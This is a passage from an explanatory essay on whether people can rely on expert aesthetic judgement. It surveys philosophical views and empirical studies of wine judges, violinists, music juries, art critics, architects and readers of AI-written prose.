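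Nguyen's preferred explanation is that being beautiful is different from *meriting* being found beautiful. He compares this to fear. A grizzly bear merits fear even if a hiker feels none, and a caterpillar doesn't, even if someone is terrified of it. An expert can tell you that a painting merits admiration, but you can't know that it is beautiful until you feel its beauty. Museums should buy paintings that merit admiration, while people should choose paintings they find beautiful for their bedrooms.

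A simpler explanation is that experts help us predict what people will enjoy. The museum's visitors may love the Turner even though the collector never will. Nguyen replies that this leaves out the sense of personal failing many people have about art they can't enjoy. His partner is sure that Tarkovsky and Bergman made valuable films, but she responds only to works that are at least a little funny, and she feels this is a failing in her. She would have no reason to feel that way if she were only predicting that she won't enjoy Bergman.

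Malcolm Budd's view also fits the cases fairly well. He thinks people can know from testimony that a work is graceful, but must experience the work to appreciate how it is graceful. Nguyen objects that if Budd were right, it would be normal to say, "I know the album is beautiful because Jane says so, I just don't see it myself." He finds this strange, though he admits other people may not.

Budd's view seems preferable because it doesn't need two kinds of beauty. The purpose of a bedroom painting can explain the collector's mistake, which is like buying an excellent trumpet to play at home when you know you will never learn. The trumpet is still excellent, and a school would be right to buy it.

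### Believing, enjoying, saying and choosing

Suppose the town also owns a concrete market hall from the 1960s. Most of the councillors find it dreary, but several architectural historians say it is one of the best buildings of its kind. Whether the councillors should accept that judgement depends on what they would use it for.

The councillors may *believe* that the building is good, with as much confidence as the historians' reliability and independence justify. None of the pessimists' arguments shows that this would be unreasonable. If relativists are right, the councillors should also ask whether the historians' standards are close to their own. Either way, the councillors will understand the building less well than someone who can explain why it is good.

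The councillors can't *enjoy* the hall on the historians' word. But the historians can tell them where to stand and what to look at, and some of them may come to like it.

It is better for a councillor to say "the historians think the hall is a fine building" than to call it fine without mentioning them. Even if the councillor isn't showing off, listeners usually assume that someone who calls a building beautiful has looked and judged for themselves. If ten councillors repeat one historian's opinion as their own, the town will seem to have eleven separate judgements when it has only one. A false impression like that matters less with directions to the bus stop, because anyone who doubts them can walk to Main Street and check.

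The council could reasonably choose to delay demolishing the hall because of what the historians say, since demolition can't be undone. A councillor choosing a picture for the kitchen has no such reason to listen to them, and should buy one that is nice to look at.

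## How reliable are trained judges of wine, music and art?

We can't check the historians who admire the market hall against an official list of good buildings, because none exists. The same is true of wine judges and music juries. But we can look for other signs of good or bad judgement, such as whether a judge who tastes the same wine twice gives it the same score. Wine and music suit such tests well, because it is easy to hide a label or turn off the sound.

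### How can you test a judge without an answer key?

David Weiss and James Shanteau suggested a way to assess judges in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argued that an expert judge must give different scores to different things and similar scores to similar things. A judge who gives every wine 85 points is perfectly consistent, and one who scores at random will spread the wines widely, but meeting both requirements usually takes attention to the wine.

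Weiss and Shanteau therefore divided one by the other. They called the result the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, because the statistician William Cochran had earlier proposed a similar ratio for another purpose:

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{variation between different wines}}{\text{variation between scores for the same wine}}$$

Suppose Nora and Paul each taste three wines twice, without knowing which glasses match, and score them out of 100.

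| Judge | Wine A | Wine B | Wine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 80, 82 | 88, 86 | 92, 94 |
| Paul | 80, 88 | 92, 84 | 88, 96 |

Nora's averages for the three wines are 81, 87 and 93, and her overall average is 87. The squared distances of the wines' averages from 87 are 36, 0 and 36, which add up to 72. The top of the ratio is that total multiplied by two, because she tasted each wine twice, and divided by two, which is one less than the number of wines. This gives 72. The bottom uses the squared distance between each score and that wine's own average. All six distances are 1 point, so their squares add up to 6. Dividing by three, one for each repeat tasting, gives 2. Nora's index is 72/2, or 36.

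Paul's averages are 84, 88 and 92, so he ranks the wines in the same order as Nora. But each of his scores is 4 points from that wine's average. Both parts of his ratio are 32, so his index is 1. Over many wines, a judge who couldn't tell them apart would tend to have an index of about 1. If a contest gave bronze medals at 80 points, silver at 85 and gold at 90, Paul would give wine B a gold based on one glass and a bronze based on the other.

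Nora could still be wrong. If she reversed her scores, giving 94 and 92 to wine A and 82 and 80 to wine C, her index would still be 36. She would also do well if she gave more points to darker wines.

*Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009) tested the index on tasks that do have right answers. Twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine starting points. The researchers calculated each golfer's index from how far the ball rolled, ignoring where the target was. The index ranked the golfers in roughly the same order as their accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. For 20 students who did difficult mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46.

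The index did worse with pilots. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk of flying in various weather conditions. The groups' scores on the index didn't differ significantly. A low score is therefore a good reason to doubt a judge, but a high one doesn't show expertise.

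### Do wine judges agree with themselves?

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor, ran the best-known test of wine judges. For *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), he tested between 65 and 70 judges at a California competition every year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. The judges didn't know about the repeats.

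Only about 10% of the wine judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

Hodgson (2009) then followed more than 4,000 wines through 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines that entered more than three of them, 47% won a gold medal somewhere, but 84% of those wines won nothing at another competition. Winning gold at one competition didn't make a wine more likely to win gold at another. Hodgson concluded that chance greatly influences which wines win.

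Chance could produce this many gold medals. If a wine had only a 12% chance of gold at each of five competitions, it would still have a 47% chance of winning at least one. A winery could therefore collect a gold medal by paying more entry fees. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*, wineries spend millions of dollars a year entering competitions, and one organiser dismissed Hodgson's findings as "hogwash".

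A better reply from the organiser would have been that competitions may disagree because they use different criteria, even if each has consistent judges. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, distinguish this kind of disagreement from the luck of which jury a wine gets. They propose adjusting for how each judge uses the scale and putting wines in the same class unless the difference between them is statistically significant. If most of the wines in a competition are about equally good, even excellent judges will have trouble ranking them, though they might still easily tell any of them from a spoiled one.

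*Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008), an Australian study, reports more favourable results for experts. It used 15 years of scores from 571 people on an advanced tasting course, three quarters of whom were winemakers. The tasters knew they were being assessed, but not which wines would appear twice. About two thirds of them ranked red wines similarly enough both times that chance was an unlikely explanation, and about half did so for white wines. Most also gave the same wine similar scores, generally while scoring different wines far apart, as Nora does, rather than bunching all their scores together.

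Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters were more consistent with reds because they could use the depth of colour as a clue to quality. Dark reds do tend to have more flavour, so colour may be a fair clue, but some of the consistency may have come from seeing the wine rather than tasting it.

In *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson applied a stricter standard to both groups. He used weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly and 0 when they match no more often than chance would produce. He proposed that an expert should reach 0.7, and fewer than 30% of the judges in either study did. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because many trained tasters do better than chance but few are consistent enough for one score from one person to mean much.

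Wine experts may also have unusually sensitive palates. The South China Morning Post's *Wine tasting* reports that John Hayes, who directs a sensory research centre at Pennsylvania State University, found that 110 wine experts were significantly more sensitive to taste than 220 consumers. Sensitivity could help someone notice leather in a cask, as Sancho Panza's kinsman did, but it doesn't guarantee that they will give the wine the same score an hour later.

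### How much does a panel help?

Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, reviews decades of research and concludes that ratings are noisy but not merely random. At the California State Fair in 2019, the correlations between two judges' scores for the same wines were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. Averaging such judges helps, because their random mistakes partly cancel out. If *r* is the typical correlation between two judges, the average of *k* judges should correlate with the average of *k* other judges like them by:

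$$R = \frac{k \times r}{1 + (k-1) \times r}$$

If single judges' scores correlate at 0.5, the combined scores of two three-judge panels should correlate at 0.75, and those of two ten-judge panels at 0.91. Gawel and Godden found that combining three tasters' scores made ratings of red wines more consistent, though the improvement was less clear for whites.

Averaging a panel's scores doesn't remove a mistake that its members share. Bodington describes an experiment in which judges scored New Jersey wines higher when told they were from California, and California wines lower when told they were from New Jersey. Hiding the label prevents this, but other influences remain, and red wines tend to get higher scores than whites. Training can also make some biases worse. In one study, knowledgeable tasters were more likely than less knowledgeable ones to favour the first and last wines in a series.

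Judges may also adjust their scores to fit their decisions about medals. In more than 8,400 ratings under a system with medals at 80, 85 and 90 points, scores clustered just below each threshold, as they would if judges decided to withhold a medal and then chose a score to match.

### Can violinists recognise a Stradivarius?

Many leading violinists prefer instruments that Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri made in Italy around three centuries ago. Claudia Fritz, a researcher in Paris, and Joseph Curtin, a violin maker in Michigan, tested whether players could tell these instruments from good new ones by playing them. Curtin sells new violins, so he has an interest in the result, but the tests were double-blind: neither the players nor the people handing them the violins knew which was which.

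In the first test, 21 experienced violinists tried three new violins and three by Stradivari or Guarneri. According to Bushwick's *Stradivarius Fails Sound Test versus Newbie Violins*, they couldn't tell old from new, although the old ones were worth about a hundred times as much. One player, John Soloninka, had expected to hear the difference. After rereading his notes, he said "it was hilarious how wrong my impressions were at the time!" (National Geographic, *Violinists can’t tell the difference between Stradivarius violins and new ones*, 2012).

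The test took place in a hotel room, and each player had only an hour. Fritz, Curtin and colleagues therefore ran a larger one in Paris, reported in *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014). Ten well-known soloists compared six new violins with six old Italian ones, including five by Stradivari. Each soloist had 75 minutes in a rehearsal room and another 75 in a 300-seat concert hall. Again, the soloists tended to prefer the new violins and did no better than chance at telling which were old.

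The researchers' selection process may have slightly favored the new violins. According to Physics Today's *Professional violinists still can’t distinguish a new instrument from a classic* (2014), they started with 13 new violins and 9 old ones and used a blind test to choose six of each, so the new violins were selected more strictly. This might have affected which group the soloists preferred, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't tell the groups apart.

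*Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* raises another objection to blind tests with live audiences. Listeners may forget how one violin sounded before the next one starts, and one violin may be louder. In a test with recordings, where listeners could switch back and forth freely, the Stradivari violins did better. This is a reason to keep an open mind about how the violins sound to an audience. The objection matters less for the soloists, who played the instruments themselves.

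These results discredit the belief, passed down by generations of experts, that a great player can feel what makes an old Italian violin special. They don't show that violinists are bad judges of violins. According to Joseph Curtin Studios' *Stradivari in Paris*, the favourite instrument in both tests was new, and players generally favoured new ones. This pattern would have been less likely if the players had chosen at random, though with so few violins, one or two outstanding new ones could have produced it.

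In *Effect of Bow Camber and Mass Distribution on Violinists' Preferences and Performance*, violinists tried the same bow set-up twice, and their overall ratings of it differed by an average of 1.4 points out of 10. By comparison, the average ratings for three different curves of the stick differed by at most 0.7. Yet all but one of the violinists rated the same curve lowest, so, like Hodgson's wine judges, they agreed more about what was bad than about what was good.

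### Do music juries judge with their eyes?

In 2013, the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay published experiments suggesting that the results of music competitions often depend on how the musicians look, although most people think they should depend on how the musicians sound. She showed people six-second clips of the top three finalists from ten classical competitions and asked them to pick each winner. People guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

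*When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) summarises Tsay's results. In one experiment, 106 people with little knowledge of classical music picked the winner 52.5% of the time from silent video, but only 25.5% of the time from sound alone. Professional musicians did much the same. Silent video still worked when Tsay reduced the performers to moving outlines.

Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, repeated Tsay's test with nine of the ten original sets of clips and found a similar but smaller effect. With new clips, people choosing between a winner and a runner-up from silent video did no better than chance. When the choice was between a winner and someone eliminated in an earlier round, people did well with sound and badly without it.

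Another weakness of Tsay's clips was that they showed performers from different angles and sometimes playing different pieces. To avoid this, Vogt and colleagues used semi-finals from four violin competitions in which the winner and two rivals had played the same passage in front of similar cameras. People still identified the winner most often from silent video. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

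| Who judged, and what they chose between | Silent video | Sound only | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay: 103 professional musicians, top three finalists | 47.0 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 33.3 |
| Mehr and colleagues: 375 people, nine of Tsay's sets | 38.7 | 29.7 | 36.4 | 33.3 |
| Mehr and colleagues: 300 people, winner or runner-up | 51.1 | 44.6 | 42.6 | 50.0 |
| Mehr and colleagues: 150 people, winner or someone eliminated earlier | 45.2 | 68.4 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
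| Vogt and colleagues: 104 people, winner and two other semi-finalists | 50.5 | 35.1 | 38.0 | 33.3 |

The "correct" answer in every row is the original jury's choice, so these experiments measure which clues let other people guess that choice, not whether the jury picked the best musician. If silent video is the best clue, the jury may have given too much weight to what it saw. Or musicians who play better may also move differently, in which case a jury that only listened might have chosen the same winner.

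Six seconds of sound may also be too little to separate three superb players. In the last of Mehr's experiments, people could hear the difference when it was larger, which supports this explanation. But in a later study, Tsay paired clips of the world's ten top-ranked orchestras with clips of regional or university ones. People who only heard the clips picked the top orchestra 53% of the time, no better than chance, while people who only saw them picked it 64% of the time. People may recognize a good orchestra faster from what they see, such as the hall or the players' clothes, than from what they hear.

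Looks probably do affect ratings somewhat. Vogt and colleagues cite an analysis of 15 studies with 1,298 participants, which found that adding video to a recording changed people's ratings by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. The ratings with video aren't necessarily worse, because audiences watch concerts as well as hear them, and a competition could reasonably reward a violinist who is exciting to watch. A jury that wants to judge only the sound should listen from behind a screen.

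It is less clear whether training helps people resist the influence of what they see. Vogt and colleagues found that people with sharper musical hearing, or with experience of the violin or viola, did better when they had only the sound. This is evidence for expertise, but it comes from only four competitions. Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025) tested 301 people with clips of Japanese high school brass bands. Musicians who had never played in a brass band did best with silent video, but brass band musicians didn't. Samma and colleagues suggest that the band players' trained hearing may have made them less influenced by what they saw. However, the band players picked the winner no more often than chance under any condition.

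### Does it matter who plays first?

Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours (2003) studied how playing order affected results at the Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels, one of the most prestigious in classical music. Because the order is drawn at random, musicians in each position in the order should do about equally well over many years. Ginsburgh and van Ours found that they didn't, and called the order of performance "a critical determinant of success". Robson cites this finding in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time* as evidence that expert judges are fallible.

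This order effect is stronger evidence against juries than Tsay's videos, because nobody thinks that the number a violinist draws for the playing order makes them play better. Bodington cites a 2005 study that found similar effects in singing and figure skating contests, whether judges scored each performer straight away or waited until the end.

Robson also describes studies of pictures. In one, right-handed people tended to prefer paintings with the main interest on the right, while left-handed people preferred it on the left. In another, people who had to explain what they liked about two paintings were more likely to prefer a representational one to an abstract one, while people who had to explain what they disliked were more likely to dislike the representational one. This may be because the representational painting was easier to put into words. Critics also have to explain their judgments,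 so the same effect might influence their reviews.

### Do critics agree because the work is good?

Agreement can be excellent evidence of accuracy. In the golf study, how close a player came to the group's average shot predicted accuracy better than the index did, with a correlation of 0.89. All the golfers were aiming at the same target, and on average they came fairly near it. Critics who agree might likewise all have noticed that a painting is good, but they might also agree because they have seen the same paintings over and over.

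The psychologist James Cutting tested that possibility in 2003 with French impressionist paintings. As Robson reports, Cutting's students liked a painting more after seeing it more often, even though they were often unaware of having seen it. Cutting concluded that repeated exposure helps maintain the canon, the works a culture treats as its greatest. Museums and publishers show people certain pictures, people come to like them, and this encourages the museums and publishers to show them again. On this account, many critics might love the same painting because they have all seen the same reproductions of it.

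Aaron Meskin and three colleagues tried the experiment with worse art. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), they used paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose glowing cottages sold widely but whom critics despised. Seeing these pictures more often made people like them less. They inferred that exposure can't fully explain the canon, because repeated exposure wouldn't make bad paintings admired.

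This result fits Hume's remark about showy works that soon become tiresome. It would be more convincing if the study had tested several bad painters, since people may have tired of something peculiar to Kinkade. Much of Cutting's explanation could also still be right. Even if exposure increases liking only for good paintings, it could determine which of a thousand good paintings become famous. A place in the canon would then be evidence that a painting is good, but not that it is better than one in a museum's storage.

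### Can the test of time tell you that a work is great?

Hume's test of time is supposed to remove accidental reasons for admiring a work. Robson thinks it does this quite well, and that anyone who accepts it must give up the pessimistic view that testimony can't provide aesthetic knowledge. People today know that Homer has pleased readers for many centuries only because those readers, or others who reported their opinions, said so. If this record lets someone know that Homer is a great poet, that person has gained aesthetic knowledge from testimony.

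A pessimist might answer that the test is whether a work survives, not what people say about it. Anthony Savile, who wrote a book on the subject, thinks a work passes if it holds people's attention for long enough, for its own sake and under an appropriate interpretation. Robson replies with the example of William McGonagall, the Victorian poet whose lament for a railway disaster begins "Beautiful Railway Bridge of the Silv'ry Tay!" Publishers still bring out new editions of his poems more than a century after his death because readers love how bad he is. You have to know what readers thought of the poems to tell McGonagall's kind of survival from Dante's.

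Robson points out that the agreement of a thousand critics can count for something even if one critic's word counts for nothing. Any single critic might be a friend of the artist, follow fashion or be swayed by the order in which the performers played. But it would be a strange coincidence if critics in different centuries had all gone wrong in the same direction for such different reasons.

Robson adds that most people already accept some second-hand judgements of this kind. Someone who has never heard Beethoven or read Shakespeare, but knows their reputations, surely knows something about how good their works are. Pessimists would find this example harder to dismiss than a friend's opinion of last night's film, although they could reply that such a person knows only that the works are probably great.

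The argument requires critics in different periods to be reasonably independent. Robson admits that critics influence each other, but notes that later generations often reject what earlier ones praised, which they wouldn't do if they were just copying. He also accepts that sexism, racism and class prejudice have kept good works out of the canon, so he treats passing the test as evidence that a work is good, but not failing it as evidence that a work is bad.

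Exposure is a harder problem than friendship or fashion because it can push every generation's judgements in the same direction. Robson replies that museums and publishers usually choose works they consider good, and that exposure affects first-hand judgements too. Someone who has seen Monet's water lilies on mugs since childhood can't escape that influence by going to see the painting. This is a fair reply to pessimists, who want people to rely on their own judgement, but it doesn't help someone who doubts both the critics' judgement and their own.

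Robson limits his examples to reputations that have lasted well over a century. The town's market hall is only about sixty years old, so the historians' praise could still turn out to be a fashion. But if the council demolishes the hall, later generations will have only photographs to judge it by.

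## Why do experts and the public disagree about art and design?

When historians admire a market hall that most councillors find dreary, each side may suspect the other of bad taste. The disagreement could have at least four causes, only some of which give the councillors a reason to change their minds.

The historians may notice more than the councillors do, such as how the roof brings daylight into the middle of the hall. Or they may have absorbed their profession's taste, so that with different teachers they would have admired brick instead of concrete. Bourdieu made a similar claim about social class. They may also have seen so many ordinary buildings that only unusual ones still interest them. Or the two groups may be answering different questions. The historians might mean that the hall is a fine example of its kind, and the councillors that they don't enjoy walking past it.

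| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Experts perceive more | Experts also do better on tests that have right answers, and other people move towards the experts' view once they notice the same things |
| Training instils a taste | Students start out agreeing with the public and drift away, and rival schools produce rival tastes |
| Exposure makes experts want novelty | Experts care more than the public about originality, and mind familiar devices that the public enjoys |
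| The groups answer different questions | The gap shrinks when everyone answers the same precise question |

More than one of these explanations could be true. An architecture course might teach students to notice more in buildings and also to look down on certain styles.

### How far apart are architects and the public?

Robert Gifford, a psychologist at the University of Victoria in Canada, has studied this gap with several colleagues. In *Architects Predict Lay Evaluations of Large Contemporary Buildings*, Brown and Gifford (2001) asked 27 lay people and eight practising architects to rate slides of 42 large buildings from the 1980s and 1990s, most of them in the United States or England. The scale ran from 1 ("terrible architecture") to 10 ("excellent architecture"), and participants were not told who had designed or owned each building.

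Architects' and the public's average scores had a correlation of only 0.14, so knowing that architects admired a building barely helped predict whether the public would like it. Careless scoring can't explain this, because each group's averages were very stable and should have correlated at about 0.84 if both groups had shared one taste.

A separate group of 25 architects, with an average of 22 years in practice, tried to predict how a typical nonarchitect would score each building. Their average prediction of 5.37 was close to the public's actual average of 5.55, whereas architects judging for themselves averaged 4.11. But the forecasters were poor at predicting which buildings the public would like. Their predictions correlated at 0.16 with the public's scores and at 0.74 with the other architects' scores. They seem to have started from their own opinions and made them a little more generous.

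| Building | Architects' own score | Architects' forecast | Public's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney headquarters, Burbank | 2.44 | 2.44 | 7.26 |
| Stockley Park, London | Not given | 6.28 | 4.74 |
| Chicago Bar Association, Chicago | 2.44 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Bank of China Tower, Hong Kong | 7.33 | 6.24 | 7.67 |

The best individual forecaster reached a correlation of 0.47. Nine of the 25 had negative correlations, which means the public tended to prefer the buildings those nine expected it to dislike. Architects with longer careers did no better than the rest.

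To find out why the forecasts had gone wrong, Brown and Gifford compared the scores with other people's ratings of the same buildings for qualities such as friendliness, originality and meaningfulness. Architects and lay people both preferred buildings they found meaningful, but they disagreed about which buildings those were. The forecasts correlated at 0.69 with architects' ratings of meaningfulness and at 0.00 with lay people's.

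Gifford, Hine and colleagues (2002), in *Why architects and laypersons judge buildings differently*, looked for the source of the disagreement by recording 59 physical features of each building. They found that architects and laypeople interpret the same features differently, so the two groups see different qualities in a building and reach different judgments about it.

The gap may be smaller for ordinary houses. *Differences between young architects' and non-architects' aesthetic evaluation of buildings* (Šafárová, Pírko and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar study of 109 people aged 21 to 28, about half of them architecture students or recent graduates. They scored 40 Czech family houses, ranging from plain white boxes with flat roofs to "McMansions" (oversized houses that mix several styles). The young architects' average score was 5.08 and the non-architects' was 5.09. Each group was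 also good at predicting the other's scores.

Equal averages don't prove that the two groups liked the same houses, since one group could love the white boxes and the other the McMansions. The accurate predictions are more informative because they suggest that young architects still understand how their friends see a house, at least for familiar kinds of building.

### Do experts simply see more?

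Museum visitors often say a child could have painted some expensive abstract picture. Hawley-Dolan and Winner (2011), in *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art*, tested this by pairing 30 abstract expressionist paintings with similar-looking ones by children, chimpanzees, monkeys and elephants. They asked 72 students, including 32 studio art majors, which painting in each pair they liked more and which was better.

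Both the art students and the other participants favoured the professional paintings, even when the researchers had swapped the labels to attribute the artist's work to a child or an animal. Mad Art Lab's *My Abstract Expressionist Could Paint That* puts their success rate at 60% to 80%, depending on the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. HuffPost (2011) reports that students who chose a Rothko tended to say that it looked planned, while those who chose a child's or an animal's painting mentioned the colours or brush strokes.

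So people with no training in art can see quite a lot in an abstract painting. But we expect a critic to do more than distinguish a Rothko from an elephant's work, and the experiment doesn't show whether the untrained students could have distinguished a good Rothko from a weak one.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used a harder test that had a right answer. Twenty art professionals, mostly gallery managers, and twenty MIT graduate students who had never taken an art course looked at reproductions of 90 twentieth-century artworks and guessed which of four price ranges each work belonged in. The chance of calling a work expensive (over $30,000) clearly rose with its real price for 14 of the professionals, but for only five of the students.

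This is good evidence that the professionals knew something the students didn't, but weaker evidence that they could see which works were better. Prices depend on fame as well as merit, some of the professionals may have recognised an artist's style, and galleries help to set the prices.

The professionals also did worse by majority vote than individually. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive art is rare, and a vote among 20 of them counted that same knowledge 20 times.

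Prelec and colleagues propose asking people to answer a question and predict how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. In their example, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The few who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outvoted. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method selects it. Across 490 questions about geography, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, this method made about a fifth fewer mistakes than majority voting.

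A majority of experts, like a majority in a public poll, can therefore be wrong even when some of its members know the answer. The method works only for questions that have a right answer. It could help a town estimate what the market hall would sell for, but whether it could help the town judge if the hall is beautiful depends on whether realists or relativists are right.

Even when people can perceive a difference, they may not prefer what experts prefer. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment by Roman Weil in which people tried to pick the odd one out of three glasses of wine, two of them poured from the same bottle. One wine came from a vintage that critics considered good and the other from one they considered bad. Tasters were right 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and those who could tell the wines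 apart were about as likely to prefer the bad vintage as the good one.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that experts just notice more, because most of the correct answers were probably lucky. If about 12% of the tasters could tell the wines apart and everyone else guessed, 41% would be right, and roughly seven in ten of those would have guessed. People who can't taste a difference have no reason to favour either wine. Even so, if everyone who tasted the difference had preferred the good vintage, it should have won about 64% of the preferences among people who answered correctly, but it won only about half.

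### Does training teach people what to like?

Goldstein and colleagues' own study gives a better idea of what training does. At 17 tastings in the United States, 506 volunteers gave more than 6,000 ratings to 523 wines, priced from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew which wine was which. Tasters rated each wine bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4. About 12% of the tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course.

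People without training liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. The researchers' model predicts that they would give a $5 wine 2.26 on average and a $50 wine 2.15, while people with training would give them 2.03 and 2.24. The trained tasters' preference for expensive wine was weak enough that it might be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups was clearer.

Price and training together accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in ratings, so two untrained tasters could easily disagree with each other far more than the average trained taster disagreed with the average untrained one.

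Goldstein and colleagues ask whether the trained tasters acquired their preferences through training or already had them, since people with unusual palates may be more likely to take a sommelier course. Their data can't distinguish between these possibilities. That would require testing the same people before and after the course.

Trained tasters' preference for expensive wine also doesn't show that they judge better. Critics influence prices, and Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that a high rating from the wine critic Robert Parker raised the price of a Bordeaux. If a course teaches people to enjoy what critics enjoy, its graduates will tend to like expensive wine, even if the critics' taste is no better than anyone else's.

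Architecture offers some of the before-and-after evidence that is missing for wine. Šafárová and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Purcell and Nasar, which suggests that first-year architecture students have tastes closer to the public's than advanced students do. Self-selection can't easily explain this, because the first-year students had already chosen architecture. The change could come from learning to see more, from learning what architects admire, or from both.

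The panel formula from the wine competitions can also be used backwards to estimate how closely any two of the Czech students agreed. The estimated correlation is about 0.75 for two architecture students and about 0.29 for two of their peers. The architecture students all came from the same faculty in Brno. They may have agreed because they had all learned to see the same things, or because they had all heard the same lecturers mock McMansions, which Czech architects often criticise.

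Comparing schools would be the best way to find out whether training improves architects' perception or initiates them into a style. If graduates of a school that teaches classical design and one that teaches modernism came to admire the same buildings, that would suggest training improves perception. If each group admired its own teachers' style, training would look more like initiation. Alexander's remark that architects often hate each other's work suggests that training is at least partly initiation.

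### Do experts get bored with what everyone else enjoys?

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne thought that people most enjoy things that are moderately complex and moderately surprising. As The Conversation points out, people's opinion of a thing can therefore change as it becomes familiar. An architect who has seen a hundred glass towers may need a stranger building to get the pleasure that a resident gets from an ordinary one. Exposure doesn't always make people want something stranger, since Cutting's students came to like the impressionist paintings they saw more often.

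Brown and Gifford's ratings give this explanation little support. Architects preferred buildings they found original (a correlation of 0.62), but so did lay people (0.51). If architects were mainly bored with simplicity, they should also have liked complexity more than lay people did, but they liked it less (a correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.41 for lay people).

A subtler version of the explanation could still fit these figures, because the two groups may find different buildings original. A tower may look daring to a resident but familiar to an architect who has seen dozens like it.

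Writing provides better evidence because it is easier to identify what experienced readers are tired of. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 people from leading American creative writing programmes to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. They gave AI models from 2024 the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

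In a second round, the researchers gave one of the models extra training on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows roughly how often each group chose the AI's passage.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, AI with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, AI trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, AI with instructions only | 29% | 51% |
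| Closer to the author's style, AI trained on the author's books | 74% | 80% |

When the AI had only instructions, experts and general readers disagreed about which passages were better written. After the extra training, both groups preferred the AI's passages, general readers by a wider margin.

Clichés explain part of the disagreement. In the first round, the trained writers tended to reject passages that a computer program could identify as AI-written, and Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute about 16% of this effect to the number of clichés in the passages. After the AI received extra training, clichés no longer made a measurable difference. The general readers never marked passages down for their AI style.

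This fits the idea that exposure changes taste, because a phrase becomes a cliché only for someone who has read it many times. It also fits the idea that experts perceive more, since a reader has to notice a cliché to dislike it. But clichés explain only a small part of the trained writers' dislike of the AI's style.

The result is evidence against the idea that experts automatically reject whatever the public enjoys. The writers were comparing the AI's writing with that of their own peers, so one might have expected them to favor the human style they had all learned. But once the features they disliked were gone, they chose the AI's writing more than half the time.

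The general readers agreed with each other about the quality of the writing only slightly more than chance would predict. Their kappa was 0.08 in the first round and 0.12 in the second, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the trained writers. An average preference among general readers is therefore a poor guide to what any one of them will like.

### Are the two groups answering different questions?

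Hawley-Dolan and Winner asked art students and other students which painting in each pair they liked more and which was better. Art students preferred the professional painting more often than the other students did, but the two groups' judgments of quality didn't differ. Whether a study finds a gap between the groups can therefore depend on which question it asks.

A newspaper could easily create a gap like this by asking critics whether a new building is good and passers-by whether they like it.

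Different questions can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because Brown and Gifford asked architects and lay people to use the same scale and still found a large gap. The two groups might have understood "excellent architecture" differently, with lay people scoring how much they liked a building's look and architects scoring how clever its design was. Hubbard (1996), in *Conflicting interpretations of architecture*, avoided imposing a scale by letting planners, planning students and members of the public sort 15 buildings by whatever criteria they chose. Brown and Gifford count this among the studies in which experts and lay people judged some qualities alike.

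Experts and the public can agree surprisingly well on practical questions. In *Wisdom or Madness?*, Mollick and Nanda (2016) compared a panel of national theatre experts with people who gave money to theatre projects on the largest crowdfunding website. The two groups largely agreed about which projects deserved funding, even though Mollick and Nanda had chosen theatre because they thought tastes might differ greatly there. When the groups disagreed, the crowd had usually backed a project that the experts would have turned down, and those projects turned out as well as the ones that both groups supported.

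This suggests that the experts were rejecting some good projects. But people who browse theatre projects and pay for them are not a random sample of the public, and many of them may know a lot about theatre. The comparison also can't show what would have happened to projects that the experts liked but the crowd didn't fund.

### What is a gap evidence of?

All four explanations predict that experts and the public will disagree, so the disagreement is little evidence for any one of them over the others. Its likelihood ratio, in the sense used for the engineer's approval of the roof, is close to 1. The councillors shouldn't conclude from the historians' praise that they must be missing something or that the historians are snobs.

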